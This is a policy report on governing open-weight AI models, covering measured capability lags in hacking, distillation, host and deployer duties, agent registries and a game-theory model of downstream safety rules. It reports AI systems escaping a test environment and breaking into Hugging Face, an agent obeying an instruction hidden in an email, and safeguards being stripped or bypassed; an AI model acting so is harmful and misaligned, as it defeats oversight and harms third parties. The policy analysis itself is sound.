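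Publication matters most when the developer is beyond a regulator's reach. California's definition covers anyone who trains a large enough model, but the state's Attorney General would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company that gives its model away. Federal sanctions have limits too. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, produced GLM-5.3 despite being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. The US standards agency NIST identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in a joint report with the House select committee on China.

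Some of these models would fall outside the rules wherever their developers were based. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a seventeenth of the American threshold and a little over half of the European one. Yet the model scored only slightly below GPT-5 on Epoch's general index of capability. OpenAI had released GPT-5 five months earlier and, by a more speculative estimate, trained it with over ten times as much computing.

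Falling costs bring in more users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*). Gomes notes that the cost of using a finished model has fallen most, while training one remains expensive.

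Distillation lets a developer save part of the cost of training. The developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without ever obtaining the stronger model's weights. It may copy some skills better than others. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such traffic can be hard to distinguish from a busy customer's. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's countermeasures, including an October 2026 limit on users' ability to alter a conversation's history.

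Theft would spread capabilities even faster, because a thief gets the model itself, possibly before its release. The thief can also run it without the developer's monitoring. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April that China's shortages of capital, talent and chips push it towards illegitimate methods, including an escalating campaign to steal American AI. The institute is partisan, and studies of published models cannot test the claim, because a thief has no reason to publish a stolen model.

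Rules for developers can slow theft and distillation, because both rely on access to a covered company's models. California already requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights, and a legislature could also require them to detect distillation. But a competitor can also develop similar capabilities through its own research, which no security measure at an American laboratory would prevent. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

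### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. The most detailed public measurement of this lag for hacking skills is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

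AISI gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest required some technical background, while the eight hardest would normally require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI then looked for closed models with a similar success rate and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4-Pro was five months behind its closest match.

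AISI also tested whether the models could carry out an entire attack in simulated networks. One network has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. The networks also have no active defenders. The published lag of "4 to 7 months" therefore combines the results of two kinds of test and is not a margin of error around one result.

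The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The gap has since narrowed, but that comparison involves few models. GLM-5.2 also caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen.

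Kimi K3 did not close that gap either. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, gained full control in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, but K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

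GLM-5.3 came closer. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported in September that the model could build complete exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. That was five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. However, the report came from a competitor of Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, and Epoch's average over many tests puts the model somewhat further back, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier.

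Other estimates of the lag cover general capability. Epoch found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for the period from January to May 2026. In a separate assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) agrees with AISI about the model's cyber skills but judges its overall ability to be similar to GPT-5.2's, from six months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a study on the forum LessWrong, draws on 17 benchmarks. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives an analyst's judgement that the gap has always been between 6 and 18 months.

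| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
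| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Interconnects | Analyst's judgement | 6–18 months |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement comes from which skills are tested. In Z.ai's own tests, reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at turning flaws into working exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Epoch's cyber index uses about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. An index weighted that way will tend to show a longer lag than one weighted towards finding flaws.

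The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. The LessWrong study measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Lags are almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, perhaps because developers of open-weight models train more heavily towards tests they can see. Testing errors may explain some of the difference, though, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a host's faulty set-up can lower the scores.

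Two models with the same average performance can also differ in reliability. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 made credible partial progress on Irregular's open-ended research problems but solved none of them. Lower reliability matters to an attacker who has only one chance to avoid detection, though it may matter little to one who can try a hundred times.

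All these figures give the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight models have caught up with. A regulator wants to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one, but nobody can measure that until it happens.

The most important omission from these studies is unreleased models. The studies measure the lag from the day a developer releases a model, but the capability exists from the day the developer has a working version. Suppose a company has a dangerous model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The published lag is five months, but the true lag is eight. The extra three months give the company more time to warn others, if it chooses to. Because the published figures leave out unreleased models, they are also of little use for judging the danger of loss of control inside the company, where staff may already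 be working with the next model.

Finally, these measurements mostly cover cyber and general skills. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results, so a four-month lag in hacking doesn't establish the same lag in biology.

### What happens to safeguards

An open-weight model that matches an older closed one on capability usually has weaker protection against misuse. The non-profit SaferAI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. It was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability but refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

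Better training would not solve this, because users can remove the safeguards a developer puts in. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a freely available tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Modified models answered requests about biological weapons and malware, including questions that the original Llama had refused (The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and could tamper with all of them (University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*). The radio station WYSU (2026) reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models stripped of their safeguards by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

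These tests show that the safeguards are easy to remove. They don't show how much the altered models would help a criminal, since answers about weapons can be wrong or useless, and Llama 3.3 is well behind the most capable models. Closed models are vulnerable too. The Next Web mentions that FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to make Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ignore their safeguards in general. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a flaw for every user at once.

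### From month 0 to month 7

If a covered developer's new model could break into small companies with weak security, an open-weight model would match it four to seven months later, based on AISI's range.

Until an open-weight model with the same capability appears, the developer controls the only source of that capability, leaving aside theft and other closed laboratories. It can postpone the release, restrict the model to vetted customers, watch for suspicious requests and ban accounts. Laws can require the developer to plan these measures and report what goes wrong. Afterward, the developer can still do all of this, but only for its own model, and a customer it bans can download the open-weight one.

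An invented example shows how much depends on when the open-weight model is released. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a month to get this kind of help, and the developer's safeguards stop 90% of them. If everyone switches to the open-weight model as soon as it is released, and nothing stops them there, the safeguards stop 90 attempts a month before the release and none after it.

- If the match comes in month 4, 40 attempts succeed in the first four months and 800 in the remaining eight. The safeguards prevent 360 of the year's 1,200 attempts, or 30%.
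- If it comes in month 7, 70 succeed before the match and 500 after it. The safeguards prevent 630 attempts, a little over half.

Perfect safeguards would prevent only 40 more attempts in the four-month case, while three more months of lag would prevent 270 more. In the second year, the safeguards prevent no attempts in either case.

The calculations overstate how suddenly protection ends, because some attackers would lack the hardware or skill to switch immediately. They also leave out what defenders might do during the delay, such as fixing the software that the new model can attack. Proposals for an "adaptation buffer" depend on defenders using the delay in this way. Without such work, a delay cannot make developer rules sufficient against a harm so grave that even one successful attack is unacceptable.

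The rules keep some value after others match a regulated developer's model. By then the developer will have a newer model with further capabilities, which others will again need time to match, and others can learn from its reports what is likely to become downloadable within months. The developer's duties on internal testing matter as much as before.

AI systems from outside the covered companies also misbehave. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites security researchers who reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though without breaking into anyone else's systems.

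A recent case looks like the misuse part of the example. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, American rules for developers did not cover the model and could not have been enough to prevent the attack. It is unclear whether a human attacker with ordinary tools would have succeeded anyway.

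### The dispute over Kimi K3

The obvious response is to impose the same duties on every sufficiently capable model, regardless of who makes it or how they release it. American policy has so far moved in the opposite direction. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported in August that the White House's voluntary tests apply only to closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, although they could cover an open-weight model later if its capabilities jump.

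That exemption followed a dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, first as a hosted service. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. MacCarthy credits the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, against restrictions on open models.

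Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation and was by then at OpenAI, argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development. Stout answered that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for the best models, and that customers switching to them is ordinary competition. Stout also argued that the alleged wrong in distillation was fraudulent access to Anthropic's service, which Anthropic was best placed to stop because it could see the accounts and payments. In Stout's view, a ban on open weights would shield Anthropic from the consequences of weak security.

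This is a good answer to the complaint about copying, but not to the complaint about misuse. A model trained without stolen answers can help an attacker as much as one trained on them. A distilled model with no dangerous skills is a matter for trade and property law.

Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that by November officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, but were considering a rule that would make American firms disclose their use of Chinese models. The House committees want to ban such models from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures could protect a water company from a hidden flaw in a model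 it uses, but would do little about attackers, who won't disclose which model they use.

### What openness is good for

Defenders of open weights have a strong case, and the Hugging Face break-in is one of their best examples. When the company's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

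A hospital or government can also run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to another company, and needn't worry that the supplier will change or withdraw it. AISI, which measures the risks of these models, uses open weights for some of its safety research. Gomes adds that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the specialised chips that AI needs, so for many countries a downloaded model is one of the few ways to build their own AI capacity.

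Gomes also argues that restrictions would push people towards unsupervised channels and foreign providers. The evidence is indirect, since it concerns smuggled chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots. But the claim is plausible, and anyone who proposes to restrict open weights should have to explain what legitimate users of open models would do instead.

Some warnings have also gone beyond the evidence. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts his warning with K3's failure to gain full control in any of the 41 exploit tests. The later reports on GLM-5.3 make K3's result less reassuring.

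### Testing models before anyone publishes them

This case does not require exempting open-weight models from safety tests. MacCarthy favours keeping them legal but testing them like closed ones, and cites Meta to show why the exemption is odd. Muse Spark 1.1, the model in Meta's testing incident, was closed. Meta then planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt the newer model from the government's tests.

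Open-weight models should face a higher pass mark on the same test, however, because a developer cannot fix or withdraw downloaded copies if the testers have missed a danger. Licence terms offer little help, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models despite an explicit prohibition. Testers should therefore judge an open-weight model by how it would behave with its safeguards removed, a standard that many models acceptable as closed services would fail.

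*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release, in which how openly a model is released depends on how safe it has been shown to be. A developer might begin with a hosted service, then give selected researchers deeper access, and publish the weights only with credible evidence that the remaining risks are manageable. Developers can make some models safer to publish by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with its GPT-OSS models. This seems more promising for biology than for hacking, because hacking knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warns in the Financial Times report that a model trained this way may fail to recognise malicious requests.

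Z.ai tried a version of staged release. In August it limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that it also delayed releasing the weights while it did safety work. The weights were public by late November. The delay gave defenders at most about three months, and Z.ai alone decided when it ended. Staged release like this postpones the risk unless someone has the authority to decide that a model is too dangerous for its weights to be released.

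The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes an incentive for leading American developers to publish capable open-weight models. These developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Those that claimed this protection would have to publish such models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that the models must be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives and still safe enough to publish, which leaves a narrow range of capability.

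For dangerous skills, the range depends on what evaluators compare a model with. If an equally capable Chinese model is already public, an American one adds little risk and may displace models that are easier to hijack. But evaluators who always reason this way would approve a model with any dangerous skill that a careless competitor's public model already had. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would sometimes mean withholding an American model that adds almost no risk.

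### Where the law stops

A licensing or testing duty works best before a developer publishes a model's weights, and at that stage only a government with power over the developer can enforce it. When the US government issued its export directive on Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos in June, the company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government order could have had the same effect on K3 once Moonshot had published its weights.

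American law also makes it hard to ban the file itself. Stout explains that an Entity List designation does not stop Americans from downloading a public model, and that export regulations generally exclude freely published software. The emergency-powers statute behind many sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Restrictions on services and transactions are more likely to survive in court than a ban on the file.

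MacCarthy thinks sceptics exaggerate the difficulty of banning a dangerous model. Governments ban plenty of things that determined criminals can still get, and a ban would remove the model from the sites and cloud services that ordinary users rely on. This is right about casual users and companies, but less reassuring about a state or a well-organised gang, which needs to obtain the weights only once.

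MacCarthy suggests requiring foreign developers to follow American safety rules if they want access to the American market, and working with China on narrow shared dangers such as biological weapons. Market access gives Washington some leverage, because even companies that publish their weights want paying customers. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that K3's licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Whether Beijing would cooperate is uncertain. The Next Web cites the Stanford researcher Graham Webster as saying that China's existing rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

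Neither measure would recall a published model, but the weights are useless without a computer that can run them. To run a model as large as K3, most people would have to rent a computer from a company that the law can regulate.

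## Duties for companies that host, adapt and deploy models

A developer cannot see much of what happens to its model once other companies have it. Some harms begin only at that stage, and the frontier laws give few duties to the hosts and deployers who could notice or stop them. Proposals to add such duties range from identity checks on cloud customers to a public register of AI agents.

### Harms that begin after release

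A firm that fine-tunes a model can make it dangerous by accident. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how a publicly available model fine-tuned on many examples of insecure code learns to write such code, but also starts advising people who are unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. The firm that did the fine-tuning can detect this if it tests the model on subjects other than programming, and can then decide not to release it. The developer of an open-weight model has no way of seeing the change. A host can remove the altered model from its servers once it learns of the problem.

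Firms that build products on models often carry out the last step in putting safety policies into practice, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of AI researchers, engineers and policy specialists. Most closed models offered as an online service have some built-in safety mechanisms, such as filters for harmful content. A firm that uses an open-weight model has to add its own, and the available tools often duplicate one another or don't work together. Even a harmless-looking product can go wrong in use. The proceedings mention medical transcription tools that put racial comments and made-up treatments into patients' records. A doctor who reads the record can catch such an error, but the developer of the underlying model would not normally see it.

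Other harms come from the permissions a deployer gives to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a general instruction using tools such as email or a web browser. For example, an agent that answers questions about invoices needs only to read the invoice database, but an employee might give it an administrator's password because that is quicker than setting up a restricted account. If the agent then follows a malicious instruction hidden in an email and changes a supplier's bank details, the harm results as much from the excessive permission as from the model's behaviour. The deployer could have seen this permission in advance and can withdraw it at any time, while the developer probably never knew about it.

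An outsider harmed by an agent may not know whom to contact. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Hugging Face could see the attack and OpenAI could see odd behaviour in its own tests, but neither knew of the link until their investigations met. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. OpenAI was running its own models, but someone harmed by an agent that a bank or start-up runs would have the same difficulty.

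People can also build harmful apps on ordinary models. "Nudification" apps, for example, turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The maker of such an app knows what it is for. App stores, search engines and payment companies can often find out, because the app has to attract customers, and each can cut off some of its business. But only the maker or the host can shut the app down. If the app uses a downloaded image model, the model's developer can neither shut it down nor cut off its business.

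### Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies could be required to check their customers, as banks are. Before renting out more than a set amount of computing power, a cloud company would have to identify the customer and whoever controls it, keep a record, and refuse customers whose details fail these checks. It would also have to watch for customers who split a large order among several accounts.

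The effect of checking large customers depends on how "large" is defined. Training a model above the American threshold takes thousands of chips running for months, so a check on customers renting at least 1,000 chips would identify almost anyone who rented enough computing power to do it. Running a finished model takes far less. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fit in the memory of fifteen chips with 192 gigabytes apiece, and the check would miss a customer who rented only those. Lowering the minimum to ten chips would catch this customer, but also many university laboratories and start-ups.

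Identity checks on large customers are therefore better for finding undeclared frontier developers, including foreign ones, than for finding people who misuse a downloaded model. A cloud company that knows a customer's name also still knows little about what the customer is doing.

### Monitoring and access rules for hosts

A company that hosts a model can learn more than one that only rents out chips. It can put a filter between the customer and the model, look for suspicious patterns of requests, and close accounts. Customers may find ways to trick the filter, but they can't delete it, because it runs on the host's machines. An open-weight model behind such a filter is better protected than a downloaded copy, whose safeguards a user can remove.

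OpenAI already applies rules of this kind to its own models. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), in April 2026 the company began to focus less on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI bases tiers of access on how much it trusts the customer and what the customer's work requires.

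The later Daybreak programme shows how much the tiers can differ. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2% in the lower tier for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and available only in the higher tier, completed 95%. OpenAI controls access by verifying customers' identities, monitoring their activity, limiting approved uses and requiring legal attestations, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

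A legislature could require similar checks from anyone who hosts a sufficiently capable model, whoever developed it. Without a legal duty, a customer turned away by a careful host can go to a careless one, and the careful host loses business. A national law would remove that disadvantage among domestic hosts, but customers could still go abroad. The law also would not affect a state or a well-funded gang that can buy its own chips.

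OpenAI lets approved security companies build its cyber models into their own services, which helps small organisations that would struggle to qualify for access alone. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this also shifts more of the oversight risk onto those companies. It cites a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of remote-management tools, which let a technician control a client's computer from elsewhere, accounted for 26% of detections. A criminal who breaks into an approved company might gain its access to both its clients and the restricted model.

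Monitoring also reduces privacy. If a hospital moved an open-weight model from its own servers to a host, a duty to monitor would mean that the host's software, and sometimes its staff, examined the hospital's requests. A law could limit this by allowing staff to read only the requests that automated filters flag.

### What OpenAI asks of hosts, deployers and users

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an October 2026 blueprint for cyber defence, calls on governments to require frontier developers, inference providers, deployers and users to "secure the systems they control." This would plausibly require hosts to protect their servers and keep customers' data separate, deployers to restrict what their agents can reach and keep records of what those agents do, and users to guard the passwords that agents use.

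OpenAI has an interest in spreading responsibility, since some of these duties would fall on companies that host competing open-weight models. But the blueprint also proposes requirements for developers, and it cites OpenAI's failures in the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.

Giving each duty to the company that controls the system makes sense, because that company can carry it out. But a host can secure its own servers and still have a customer use a model on them to attack someone else. A law would therefore need a separate duty for hosts to look for serious misuse and act on it.

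Deployers should not have to guarantee what they cannot check, such as whether the underlying model is honest. The developer and outside evaluators should certify that. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users generally can't detect a tendency such as deception in a model or deal with it competently. Users may even be the victims if a system tries to defraud or blackmail them. It is reasonable to expect deployers to test their own changes, give an agent only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve irreversible actions, and have a way to stop the agent.

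### Identifying and registering agents

These duties are hard to enforce if nobody can tell whose agent did the damage. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed an early remedy, an identifier that shows when an AI agent is involved and can link its actions to its user, developer and deployer. An attached "agent card" would hold further information.

Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company, from "certification", which provides assurance about how a particular agent behaves. An "agent ID" keeps the certificates and other information together. Identity binding could, for example, attach the identity of the person controlling an agent to its internet phone calls, making scams easier to trace. Chan and colleagues want this link to be possible but not necessarily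 compulsory. They accept that it would not settle who is to blame, since an employee, a manager and their employer might all share responsibility.

*Who Owns This Agent?* outlines a system that would disclose less than requiring agents to identify their operators at all times. Someone affected by an agent could send evidence of the interaction to the company responsible, which would quickly match it to the agent's run. In the Hugging Face case, this might have shortened the three days between the victim's public disclosure and the internal alert at OpenAI. Hugging Face would still have needed a way to find the right company, and the system would have to work against attackers who hide their tracks.

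Hadfield would go further and create a public register of agents. A corporation must normally file an address where someone suing it can deliver legal papers. Hadfield argues that agents that sign contracts or hire people need something similar, because holding users responsible doesn't help if nobody can find them. Anyone who did business with an agent would have to verify its registration. Hadfield describes the register as providing a kind of "off-switch" for agents that break the rules. The authorities could revoke an agent's registration, and lawful businesses would then stop dealing with it.

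The same paper proposes registration for frontier models. Developers would give the government confidential information about training, tests and known risks, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. Software might check a model's registration every time a customer sent a request. Foreign developers would have to register to have paying customers in the country. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should also have to check that it is registered. That question matters a great deal if open-weight models are nearly as capable as closed ones.

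Registration would work best for agents that need other people's cooperation. A shopping agent is useless if no shop will sell to it, so the threat of losing its registration is serious. Registration would do less to restrain an agent that steals passwords, because it doesn't need anyone to accept its registration. Websites could refuse unregistered agents, but an attacker's agent can pretend to be a person. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were not supposed to be on the internet at all, so a register of agents doing business there might not have included them.

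Agent IDs are still worth developing, mainly because they would make careless deployers easier to find. In August 2026 an open letter on OpenAI's website urged frontier companies to ensure that agents' identities are "traceable and accountable". But a permanent public record of all agents would reveal a lot about their users, so for agents that only carry out small personal tasks, it seems better to start with IDs that can be looked up on request.

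### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has directly targeted a harmful use of AI by banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate content without the consent of the person shown. The ban covers tools built to make such material, services without adequate protection against this misuse, and the deliberate use of AI to make it (Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)).

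The EU's ban on nudify apps does not depend on a computing threshold. It covers even a tiny company with a small image model if its app undresses people, and requires nothing from the developer of a powerful model that cannot make such images. In Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority says the rules concern a system's intended purpose and use, and do not prohibit the technology itself. The ban can also cover large developers. It followed an outcry after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, briefly produced sexualised images of real people.

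National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 3% for breaches of the general-purpose AI rules. On the first day, the European Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). App stores are often the main way people reach these apps, the Romanian site Ziare reports in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

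Enforcement began slowly. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, nine of the EU's ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed their regulators fifteen months after the deadline. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wants oversight to cover the whole distribution chain, including payment services. That would help with sites hosted outside the EU, whose operators may ignore European regulators but still need European customers to find and pay them.

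One day's evidence is too little to judge the ban, and some sites may close once fines begin. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards. A rule covering only frontier developers could not have had the same effect, because many of these apps do not depend on a frontier developer's servers.

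### Why weak rules for downstream firms can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how lawmakers could make products less safe by moving safety duties from developers to the firms that use their models.

The game has a developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and an application firm, which adapts it for customers. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, and the application firm sees the result and decides how much to add. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

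In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. If the developer brings safety to *s*₀ and the application firm raises it to *s*₁, their profits are:

- Developer: *δrs*₁ − *c*₀*s*₀²
- Application firm: (1 − *δ*)*rs*₁ − *c*₁(*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *δ* is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine each firm's costs. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last.

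Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than it earned. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the application firm, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. The developer knows that the application firm must meet this standard even if the developer invests nothing. In that case, the developer has no costs and still receives 0.245, half the revenue from a product with a safety level of 0.49. The application firm has to make all the safety investment. Its profit falls to about 0.005, but that is still better than leaving the market. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

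In this example, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, by almost a quarter in the worst case, while one somewhat above 0.50 makes it safer. The table shows several cases calculated from the same formulas.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Application firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application firm's profit |
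|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the application firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the application firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.30 for the developer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1 for the application firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple game, there is always some weak minimum for the application firm that backfires if both firms receive part of the revenue. The effect is worse when the developer's share is larger. They also solve 49,686 versions of a game in which the firms invest in both performance and safety, and find the same effect under several ways of bargaining over revenue.

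The last row of the table shows that with suitable minimums for both firms, the product is safer and both firms earn more than they would without regulation. They cannot easily reach this outcome without a legal minimum, because once the developer has invested, the application firm would profit from doing less than it had promised.

The game gives some support to rules for developers alone. In the example, a binding minimum for the developer makes the product safer, and the application firm still adds 0.25. But the rule gives the application firm no reason to add more, and the developer would rather leave the market than meet a minimum above about 0.68, so the product's safety can reach only about 0.93. Laufer and colleagues similarly find that regulating the developer alone can fall short of the highest levels of safety. They don't show that it falls short of what society needs, because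 the game doesn't include an estimate of real risks.

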